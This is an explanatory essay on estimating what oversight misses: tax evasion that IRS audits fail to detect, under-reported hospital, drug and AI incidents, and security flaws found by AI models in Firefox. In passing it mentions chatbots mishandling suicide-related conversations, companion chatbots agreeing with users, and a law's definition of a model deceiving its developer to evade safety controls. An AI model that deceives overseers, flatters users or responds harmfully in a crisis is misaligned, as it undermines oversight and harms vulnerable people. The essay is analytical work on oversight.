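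The full model also includes people's attitudes to risk, but the reasoning is similar. As income rises, the fixed cost becomes trivial compared with the amount at stake. The argument holds only if the share of income people want to hide does not shrink towards zero as they get richer. It would fail if the prospect of a penalty made very rich people almost entirely honest, because they would then have almost nothing to conceal.

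Raising the audit rate increases the chance of catching unconcealed evasion, but if audits can't detect concealed evasion, it also gives people a stronger reason to pay for concealment. If the chance of catching unconcealed evasion in the example were 10 per cent instead of 25 per cent, concealment would save only 0.3 per cent of income and would be worth buying only for people with incomes above $10 million. The IRS audits the very rich unusually often, which gives them a second reason, besides their high incomes, to pay for concealment.

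The people who evade the most tax can look the most honest if their evasion is harder to detect. If ordinary earners hid 5 per cent of their income and examiners found four-fifths of the hidden amount, the measured evasion rate would be 4 per cent. If top earners hid 10 per cent and examiners found a twentieth of the hidden amount, the measured rate would be 0.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they are close to the actual results of the random audits.

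The model shows only that concealment could explain those results. How people respond to audits has to be studied separately. Some concealment costs little. A self-employed plumber can hide income by taking cash, so examiners probably miss some evasion at every income level.

### Correcting for targeted selection

Random audits are expensive, and the IRS now does fewer of them. The first sample, for tax year 2001, had about 45,000 returns, but most samples since tax year 2017 have had about 4,000, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The IRS has therefore been looking for ways to learn about all taxpayers from its ordinary audits, which are far more numerous.

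Researchers can estimate each return's chance of an ordinary audit and give more weight to audited returns that had a low chance. The Westat team estimated chances ranging from 0.004 per cent to 23.1 per cent. This method works only if the information on the return fully explains the IRS's choice, so that audit results for the other returns are missing at random. If an examiner picked a return because of a tip from a former employee, for example, the weights would not correct for it.

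The Heckman correction, named after the economist James Heckman, is meant to account for reasons for selection that the data do not record. Roy, Collins and two IRS colleagues tested it on returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, and presented the results at the same conference. They first used each return's contents to estimate its chance of an ordinary audit. They then calculated an extra term for each audited return, which was larger when the audit had been less likely. If the IRS audited a return that looked unremarkable, someone may have had an unrecorded reason to suspect it. The team included this term in a model that predicted audit results, so that the model could separate the effect of selection from that of the return's contents. To predict the result of a random audit, they set the term to zero.

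The team built one model from only the random audits for 2010 to 2014 and another that also used the ordinary audits, with the correction applied. They then compared both models' predictions with the results of the random audits for 2015.

| Returns claiming the credit | Actual average change in tax | Predicted from random audits alone | Predicted from both, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
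| Business receipts under $25,000, or none | $1,743 | $1,765 | $1,658 |
| Business receipts of $25,000 or more | $6,195 | $7,617 | $6,854 |

The ordinary audits helped where random audits were scarce. For returns with larger business receipts, the team had only 943 random audits, and adding 52,293 ordinary ones cut the prediction error from 23 to 11 per cent. For the other returns, the team had 12,060 random audits, and adding the ordinary ones made the prediction slightly worse.

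The correction worked better for predicting the size of an adjustment than for predicting whether a return needed one. Both models estimated the share of returns with no change to within two percentage points. But the team concluded that models trained on ordinary audits could still be biased when predicting whether a return needed an adjustment, and that simple corrections might not be enough. One likely reason is that IRS staff screen out many honest returns before an ordinary audit begins, so the data contain too few returns that looked suspicious but turned out to be fine. The team got better results by using only random audits to predict whether a return needed an adjustment, and both kinds of audit to predict its size.

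They could discover this only because they had a random sample to check against. An overseer with only targeted audits could calculate the same correction but would not know whether it worked.

### Estimating what examiners overlook

The Heckman correction adjusts for how the IRS selects returns, but not for evasion that examiners miss. To estimate the missed evasion, the IRS uses detection controlled estimation, which compares examiners. If the IRS assigns similar returns to examiners more or less at random, an examiner who consistently finds more evasion is probably better at finding it. The IRS estimates what the best examiners would have found on every return and treats that as the true amount of evasion.

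*Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021) gives an example in which 10 per cent of examiners find all evasion and the other 90 per cent find a fifth of it. Together they find 28 per cent of the evasion, so the true amount is about 3.6 times what they find.

GAO reports that the adjustment raised the IRS's estimate of the tax that individuals avoided by under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. Almost half of the higher estimate is therefore tax that no examiner found.

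IRS officials told GAO that they did not know whether the method's figure is too high or too low. It will be too high if the examiners who seem best are claiming tax that people don't owe, and too low if some evasion escapes every examiner. The officials said the results were difficult to check in the field because the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

A small IRS experiment suggests that comparing examiners with each other can miss some tax problems. The agency had two groups of examiners review the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million. One group specialised in very wealthy taxpayers, and the other normally carried out random audits. In the initial results, the specialists generally identified different potential problems from the random-audit examiners. If none of the random-audit examiners would have found those problems, comparing those examiners with each other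 could not reveal them. Guyton and colleagues make the same argument about foreign accounts, which even thorough examiners almost never found, so they estimate offshore evasion separately.

### The dispute over who does the undetected evasion

Detection controlled estimation produces a total for evasion but does not show who evaded. Economists disagree about how to divide that total among taxpayers, and the division affects estimates of inequality. Gerald Auten and David Splinter estimate that the top 1 per cent's share of US national income before tax rose by 3.0 percentage points between 1962 and 2014. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate a rise 4.6 points larger. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”*, attribute 1.6 points of the difference to unreported income, more than to any other cause.

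The argument began with a 2021 draft of the Guyton study, which multiplied the evasion examiners found on each return by a fixed factor, about 3.4 in most cases. Auten and Splinter objected that examiners who find a lot of evasion tend to be thorough, so they probably miss little. Multiplying their findings would then add evasion that never happened and make some taxpayers look much richer than they are. Auten and Splinter proposed a factor that fell from 8 for the smallest findings to 1 for the largest, which reduced estimated evasion at the top of the income distribution.

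Reck and colleagues accepted that this error occurs but pointed to an opposite one. A rich evader who got a weak examiner would receive too small a factor and end up too low in the income ranking. When they applied sliding factors to each person's total income, estimated evasion by the top 1 per cent fell, as Auten and Splinter had said. When they applied the factors to each type of income separately, which is closer to how the IRS makes its own adjustment, estimated evasion at the top stayed about the same or rose. They concluded that the original method could be wrong in either direction. The Guyton team later acknowledged that the criticism had found a real gap in the method, and the 2025 version uses a range of assumptions instead.

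The two sides also disagree about how undetected evasion is distributed. According to Iselin and Reck, Auten and Splinter assume that it is spread across incomes in the same way as the evasion that random audits detect. This gives the top 1 per cent about 18 per cent of unreported income throughout the period. An advantage of this assumption is that it is based on audits of a representative sample. Piketty, Saez and Zucman instead assume that people hide each type of income in proportion to how much of it they report. In their 2023 paper, *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)*, they object that reported income has become much more concentrated, so Auten and Splinter can find little change in the overall concentration of income only by assuming that unobserved income has become much more equal.

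Auten and Splinter have a good argument against the proportional method, which assigns hidden income to people in proportion to what they report, and none to those who report losses. People who hide income look poorer than they are, so the method gives too much to people who already look rich. In the random audits, the bottom tenth of taxpayers by reported income accounted for 21 per cent of the under-reporting that examiners found. When Guyton and colleagues ranked taxpayers by corrected income instead, the bottom tenth accounted for only 1.4 per cent. Iselin and Reck partly agree with the criticism. When they assigned hidden income to whole income groups instead of individuals, unreported income added 0.52 points to the growth in the top 1 per cent's share, 0.63 points less than under the method of Piketty and colleagues.

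For the years around 2010, the evidence favours putting the top 1 per cent's share of unreported income above 18 per cent. Offshore accounts and private businesses belong disproportionately to the rich, and the random audits barely examined either. Reck and colleagues note that Auten and Splinter did not dispute this. Guyton and colleagues put that share between 21.9 and 39.4 per cent, including the evasion that the IRS infers from differences between examiners. The evidence does not show where in that range the true share lies, and Reck and Zucman, who helped produce the estimate, are parties to the dispute.

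The trend since the 1960s is harder to establish. Pass-through businesses have become far more important since 1986, but the IRS last audited a random sample of partnerships in 1982.

### What carries over to other kinds of oversight

An AI regulator that does both targeted and random examinations could run the same check that revealed the missing evasion. Suppose it investigates 50 suspicious companies out of 500 and finds 40 serious failures, while its random inspections imply only 10 failures across all 500. Either the random inspections are missing failures, or the random sample happened to include too few failing companies. The regulator can conclude this without assuming anything about the companies it has not examined.

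The fixed-cost argument could also apply, by analogy, to companies. A large AI developer can more easily afford lawyers, complicated subsidiaries or a special effort to pass a known test, so a standard inspection might miss more at large developers than small ones. But the tax evidence does not show that AI developers behave this way.

Comparing examiners would also work for AI tests if several teams examined similar systems, but it would have the same limit as it does for the IRS. If every team in the hidden-objective exercise that Rao and colleagues describe had lacked access to the training data, comparing their results would not have shown that they had missed anything.

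The IRS has advantages that most overseers of AI lack. It has a list of filed returns, so it can sample them at random, and it can legally require people to answer its questions. A filed return also stays the same while the examiner studies it, whereas a company may update an AI system several times during an audit. Tax examiners can measure every error in dollars, but no common unit measures both a leaked password and an unfair rejection of a job applicant.

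The IRS also receives independent records from employers and banks. GAO reports that people misreport about 1 per cent of income when these records are extensive and about 55 per cent when there are few or none. The kind of work explains part of the difference, since wages come with records and self-employment income usually doesn't. For AI systems, the closest equivalent would be usage records from the cloud companies that host them, which an overseer could compare with the developers' reports.

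## What do incident reports leave out?

Nobody has a list of the harms that AI causes to match the IRS's list of tax returns, so overseers rely heavily on people who notice a harm and report it. The number of reports they receive is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability that a harm is reported

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of incidents combines the effects of how much people use a system, how safe it is, and how much attention journalists pay to it. The count for a chatbot could therefore rise even as its developer makes it safer, because more people are using it and journalists are taking more interest in it.

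| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 25 million | × 2.5 |
| Harmful conversations per million | 40 | 20 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful conversations | 400 | 500 | × 1.25 |
| Share reported | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Reports | 20 | 40 | × 2 |

Reports double from 20 to 40, even though each conversation is half as likely to cause harm. Total harm rises by a quarter. A regulator who sees only the number of reports can't work out either change, because the reports would also have doubled if use and reporting had stayed the same and the chatbot had become twice as dangerous.

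Separating the three quantities requires measuring harm or exposure independently of the reports. Medical researchers have done this more thoroughly than researchers in most other fields.

### Harm that hospital staff did not report

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) studied a national sample of patients discharged from hospital in October 2008 who were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It found that 27 per cent of them had been harmed by their medical care. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported 293 of these cases of harm internally. According to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012), all 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the cases, or 14 per cent.

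Even among the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability, staff reported only 2. The unreported events included four deaths from excessive bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

How the harm happened made more difference. Staff reported every fall, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Hospitals often train staff to report falls, which happen at a definite moment, whereas an infection develops over days and may look like an ordinary complication. Hospital administrators thought that staff had not recognised 62 per cent of events as reportable, often because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Including those would have raised the share reported to only 38 per cent.

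The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018, this time checking hospitals' other surveillance systems as well as their incident reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found a marked improvement, though hospitals still missed 49 per cent of harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 per cent, which leaves about 35 per cent that they definitely captured. Hospitals were again no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, and more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures.

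Hospitals failed to report many harm events even when they had a legal duty to do so. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that 15 of the 94 events that hospitals captured met the criteria for a mandatory report to the federal government or a state, and that hospitals reported five of them. State rules applied to eight of these events, and hospitals reported one. Two of the seven unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. These are small numbers, but the inspector general's earlier study found the same pattern, with hospitals reporting three of the 35 events that state rules required them to report. Confusion about the criteria probably explains part of the gap. One hospital did not report an infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewing doctors found that it had developed more than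 three days after admission.

### Unreported drug reactions

Most countries ask doctors to report suspected side effects of medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for drug reactions and compared the results with official reports. In the median study, 94 per cent of the reactions went unreported.

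The share of reactions that went unreported was between 82 and 98 per cent in the middle half of the studies. To estimate the true number of reactions, someone would have to multiply the number of reports by about 6 if the share were 82 per cent, and by 50 if it were 98 per cent.

General practitioners seem to have reported serious reactions more often than mild ones, but across five studies they still left a median of 80 per cent of serious reactions unreported. In hospitals the median for serious reactions was 95 per cent, so severity made little difference there.

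Reporting also varies widely between types of reaction. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0 to 130 per cent of the number of admissions. A figure above 100 per cent suggests that the hospital records also missed cases, so even an independent count may be incomplete. Fatal reactions tended to be better reported, but some conspicuous reactions are seldom reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4 per cent of the study's 674 episodes over six years reached the national reporting programme.

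No single multiplier can correct for this. Multiplying every count by 17, to allow for 94 per cent under-reporting, would increase the total but leave the ranking of dangers unchanged, with the reactions that doctors rarely report still at the bottom.

### How an AI failure gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through before it appears in a public AI incident database. If a bank's scoring model wrongly refuses people loans, for example, someone must first detect the harm and attribute it to AI. A record of it must exist and survive, and the record must reach somebody willing to report it. A database must then pick up the report, and the case must meet that database's definition of an incident.

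A harm appears in the database only if it passes all six stages, so small disadvantages at each stage multiply. A harm with an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage has a 26 per cent chance of appearing. With a 50 per cent chance at each stage, the overall chance is below 2 per cent.

The incidents most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and their victims speak English and have the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads online until the company issues a statement. They contrast this with a hypothetical credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

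Some harms are hard to record even when people know about them. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that two leading databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually, such as a loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear. Editors of the AI Incident Database describe a related difficulty in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear whether an editor should record this as one incident or as a separate one for each family.

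Companies know about many failures that never become public, and legal risk gives them a reason not to disclose them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that a company that documents harm may be creating evidence that could be used to sue it. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute to it, but many instead collect complaints and bug reports internally, without calling them incidents.

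### Who fills the databases

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD monitor also held 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Both databases rely mainly on news coverage, but they collect it differently.

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles for its editors to review. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (84 per cent) came from 123 named contributors, and the rest came from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors who described their methods said they submitted incidents they happened to read about.

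*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors of the database. If a few of them had less free time one year, the number of recorded incidents could fall without any change in AI.

The OECD monitor is largely automated. A language model sorts news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries, so a long court case can inflate the count. The monitor also picks up some articles about a type of harm rather than a particular incident.

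The choice of database can change the result of a study. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so the split may partly depend on which copy they kept. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both, a method called capture-recapture. But these databases probably draw on many of the same news stories, so a case missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

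### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases only to set a lower bound on harm. They then estimate harm and exposure from other sources, and give no answer if experts cannot agree to within a factor of 100.

Their main case study is about conversations in which Americans ask chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and whether that number changed between 2024 and 2025.

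The counts differed greatly between the databases. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

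To estimate exposure, the researchers first estimated how many Americans used a chatbot each week: about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

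To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models responded to difficult conversations of this kind. They estimated that 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. This implies that the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while their share of relevant conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

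When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they put a 59 per cent probability on exposure having grown while harm per conversation fell. They put 10 per cent on both having risen and 32 per cent on the trend being too unclear to classify.

The fall in harm per conversation depends entirely on OpenAI's results from August 2025 onwards. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that every other company's chatbot improved as much, even though ChatGPT was losing market share. They note that companion chatbots such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users. If those products did not improve, the true fall was smaller. The study measured poor responses, and nobody knows how many led to injury or death.

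Annual totals can also obscure changes within a year. By the researchers' figures, chatbots mishandled roughly 31,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025. The number must have been far higher in mid-2025, when many more people were using chatbots and the models had not yet improved. Someone who saw only the annual totals would think the problem was still growing at the end of 2025.

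The method works less well for deliberate harm. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attacks usually go unreported. When the researchers applied it to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify either trend.

### Crash and medical device reports

A company can report an incident only if it learns that it happened. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles and cars with driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but need an attentive human driver. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a crash may be reportable if the system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds.

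Self-driving vehicles usually record detailed data and can send it to the company promptly. Cars with driver assistance are mostly privately owned, and some transmit very little. Their manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. In an early release of the figures, NHTSA said data sent from the vehicle was the most common source of reports.

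Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reports alone whether a company with 100 crashes is more dangerous than one with 50.

The figures also changed in June 2025 because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a self-driving one, and it eliminated most duplicate reports. Totals from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the system as an early warning of possible defects. The reports serve that purpose well enough, because a single unusual crash can justify an investigation even if nobody knows the crash rate.

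The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, including those that use AI. But many people get health advice from AI products that are not medical devices. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from December 2025 in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information. Of those, about 72 per cent had used ChatGPT and only 15 per cent had used a healthcare provider's product. As of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. Even a complete set of device reports would therefore miss much of the harm from AI health advice.

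### Which AI incidents companies must report

Lawmakers have started to require reports of AI incidents, but mostly for a narrow set of systems or for very severe events. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has to combine or publish these reports, and that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

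California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The National Law Review lists what counts:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or loss of control over a model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
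- a model deceiving its developer in order to get around safety controls.

While the bill was still under debate, a committee of the California State Assembly described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A single suicide after a long conversation with a chatbot would probably not meet that description.

The law requires the report to explain why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The developer therefore has to recognise that an incident meets the definition, which many hospitals failed to do. The public does not yet know how many reports have been filed under the law. ObjectSecurity, a security company, says the state must publish anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027.

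New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like the California law, it covers only a handful of developers and is limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The federal requirement announced in October 2026 also concerns security incidents.

McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have experience collecting such data and companies are less likely to resist. That may well be the most practical approach. But official statistics would at first contain mostly security incidents, however common other harms are, and readers could easily conclude that hackers are the main danger from AI.

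### When trends are reliable

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because a stable bias cancels out. If people report 5 per cent of harms in both years, twice as many reports means twice as much harm, even if nobody knows the reporting rate. They add that the method of measurement must stay the same.

Reporting in American hospitals changed considerably between October 2008 and October 2018. The share of patients harmed fell slightly, from 27 to 25 per cent, while the share of harmful events that hospitals captured rose from 14 to at least 35 per cent. If the number of events per harmed patient stayed about the same, hospital records would have shown harm more than doubling. Some of the increase may have come from the inspector general counting other surveillance systems in the second study, but a change in what counts as a record would mislead readers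 in the same way.

Reporting of AI incidents is also likely to change. New laws and media attention may encourage reports, while lawsuits may make companies more cautious about what they write down. People may also report incidents less as they become familiar. Hospital administrators said that staff sometimes failed to report an event because it happened so often, and journalists are unlikely to cover chatbot errors as eagerly once they are common. If so, reports could level off while harm keeps rising.

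Trends in incident reports can mislead even if people always report the same share of each kind of harm, such as 50 per cent of sudden harms and 2 per cent of slow ones.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden harms | 100 | 60 |
| Slow harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| All harms | 1,100 | 2,060 |
| Reports | 50 + 20 = 70 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

The number of reports stays the same while harm nearly doubles, because more of the harm is of a kind people rarely report. Counting each kind separately would reveal the change if the reports contain enough detail to sort them.

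An overseer can also calculate how much reporting would have to change to overturn a conclusion. If reports double while exposure triples, harm per use must have fallen unless the share of harms reported dropped by at least a third. Whether a drop that large is plausible depends on how news coverage, reporting rules and the database's staff changed over that period.

Trends in incident reports are most reliable for narrow kinds of harm that people nearly always report. If staff already report every fall, better reporting can't raise the count. Reporting could still get worse, and a kind of harm that is well reported in one setting may not be in another. A 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes had failed to report 43 per cent of the falls that put their Medicare residents in hospital with major injuries.

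## What do newly found security flaws say about those not yet found?

Incident reports begin with harm that somebody noticed. A security flaw exists before anyone notices it, so researchers can search the same code again with better tools and learn what earlier searches missed. In 2026, researchers used AI models as such tools and found hundreds of flaws in a web browser that experts had spent years searching.

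### Records of where people searched

Several public databases list known security flaws. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Christey and Martin, who have each helped maintain such a database, describe in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) how a flaw gets into one. A researcher chooses a program, searches it with whatever skills and tools they have, and decides whether to publish what they find. The database's staff then have to notice the publication and accept it. No database monitors every source, and staff find it especially hard to keep up with reports in many languages.

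One researcher's interests can look like a trend in security flaws. In August 2008 a single researcher using simple methods caused a spike in reports of one type of flaw. Another researcher had published many flaws in industrial control systems but began keeping the details private because they gave his new business an advantage. If others did the same, the recorded number of flaws would fall even though the systems were no safer.

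Counting rules also differ. Christey and Martin note that one database may give ten flaws a single entry while another gives each flaw its own. For version 150 of the Firefox browser, Mozilla listed 316 flaws found by its own staff under three CVE entries, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Some other browser makers create no entries for flaws they find themselves. Severity scores are unreliable too, because a report with few details often gets the score for the worst possible case.

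A product with few recorded flaws may be well built, or nobody may have looked at it closely. People nevertheless use counts of recorded flaws to decide which of two products is safer. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, argues against this practice.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Suppose two people proofread a book separately. If the second finds nearly every error the first marked, there are probably few left, but if the second finds hardly any of them, both have probably missed a lot. This is the idea behind capture-recapture, which works only if the searches are independent and every error is about equally easy to find. If one person checks the spelling and the other checks the dates, their lists will barely overlap even when few errors remain. Two people who run the same spellchecker will get matching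 lists, however many errors it misses.

Security researchers call it rediscovery when a second person independently finds a known flaw. Two studies measured how often this happens in 2017, mainly to inform a debate about whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying or report them to the software's maker. Secrecy is less risky if other people rarely find the same flaws.

For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The collection covered 2002 to 2016, and every exploit in it used a "zero-day" flaw, meaning one with no public fix. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended. Outsiders typically found and disclosed 0.87 per cent of the flaws within 90 days and 5.76 per cent within a year. Over the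 whole 14 years, the figure was 40 per cent. On average, a flaw stayed undisclosed for 6.9 years after its first discovery.

Ablon and Bogart thought the small overlap could mean that flaws are plentiful, that they are very hard to find, or both. They also suggested that private groups may look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different methods. In that case the overlap would be small even if few flaws remained.

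*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used the makers' own records instead. It counted how many of 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, had been reported by at least two separate parties.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 (10.8%) |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 (21.9%) |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 (14.0%) |
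| OpenSSL encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 (3.5%) |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 (12.7%) |

These are revised figures. The first version of the study gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted some duplicates generated by Google's testing software.

Herr and colleagues disputed RAND's conclusion that the yearly rediscovery rate is as low as 6 per cent. They pointed out that RAND had usable dates for only about 127 flaws and did not publish its data, so nobody could check the result. But they accepted that the two studies addressed different questions. RAND's collection contained only flaws that specialists had turned into working exploits, whereas the makers' records include any serious flaw that somebody reported. Figures from Bugcrowd, which connects researchers with firms that pay for flaws, suggest that the kind of flaw counted affects the rate. Its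 researchers rediscovered 16.9 per cent of flaws in the most severe category, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two.

Both studies probably missed some rediscoveries. Once a maker publishes a fix, researchers have little reason to report the same flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could find duplicates only in the short period before the fix. Records were also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one. RAND compared a private collection with public disclosures, so it could not tell whether another group secretly held the same flaws. In slides on the study, Ablon (2017) wrote that comparing several private collections would have been ideal.

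In both datasets, most flaws had only one known finder. We would expect this if many more flaws remained unfound, but it is weak evidence of how many, because the searchers were not independent and had limited time. In a University of Idaho thesis, Wright tried to estimate that number directly for one software package and got a figure far above the number of known flaws.

### A better search of the same code

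Firefox is a good test of earlier searches because many people had already examined it. Mozilla pays outsiders who report flaws and runs fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of junk input to see whether it crashes. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month throughout 2025, then 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use at the time, found about 310 of the 423, including 271 fixed in Firefox 150.

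Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. In the new system, engineers ask the model to find a flaw in one part of the code. The model must write and run a test that demonstrates the flaw, which eliminates most wrong guesses. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in Firefox 148, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla credits the increase to better models and better ways of using them. It also ran many of these searches in parallel, so the discoveries reflect more searching as well as a higher detection rate.

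The results give a rough estimate of how much the earlier searches missed. At 20 to 30 a month, Mozilla fixed about 300 flaws in 2025. If the 310 or so that Mythos Preview found were already in the code that year, the 2025 searches found at most about half of the flaws then present (300 out of 610), and less if Mythos Preview also missed some. The share could be higher if some of the 310 were new. Mozilla has not published the ages of all 310, but its sample of 12 recently found flaws includes one that was 15 years old and one that was 20.

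Nothing in the 2025 record indicated this. A steady or falling number of discoveries can mean that few flaws remain, or that the searchers have found most of what their methods can detect. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and fuzzers can detect only 300 of them. After several years the fuzzers have found 280, new discoveries have almost stopped, and 720 flaws remain. Someone who tests an AI model with the same set of questions every month would face the same problem.

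This makes older evidence of progress harder to interpret. Ozment found in his dissertation that people were discovering flaws in the OpenBSD operating system at a declining rate. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, cites an argument that testing large systems soon brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. Both are consistent with software getting safer, but also with a method running out of flaws it can detect.

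The Next Web quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Any fixed piece of code must have a finite number of defects, but the claim that defenders can find them all is a prediction, and Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet done so. The prediction would have better support if an even more capable model searched the same code and found very little. Mozilla also keeps changing Firefox, which can introduce new flaws.

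### Flaws in other software

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. By 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November, including some that other Claude models had found. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Some of the confirmed flaws were already known, and maintainers may never fix others that they consider unimportant.

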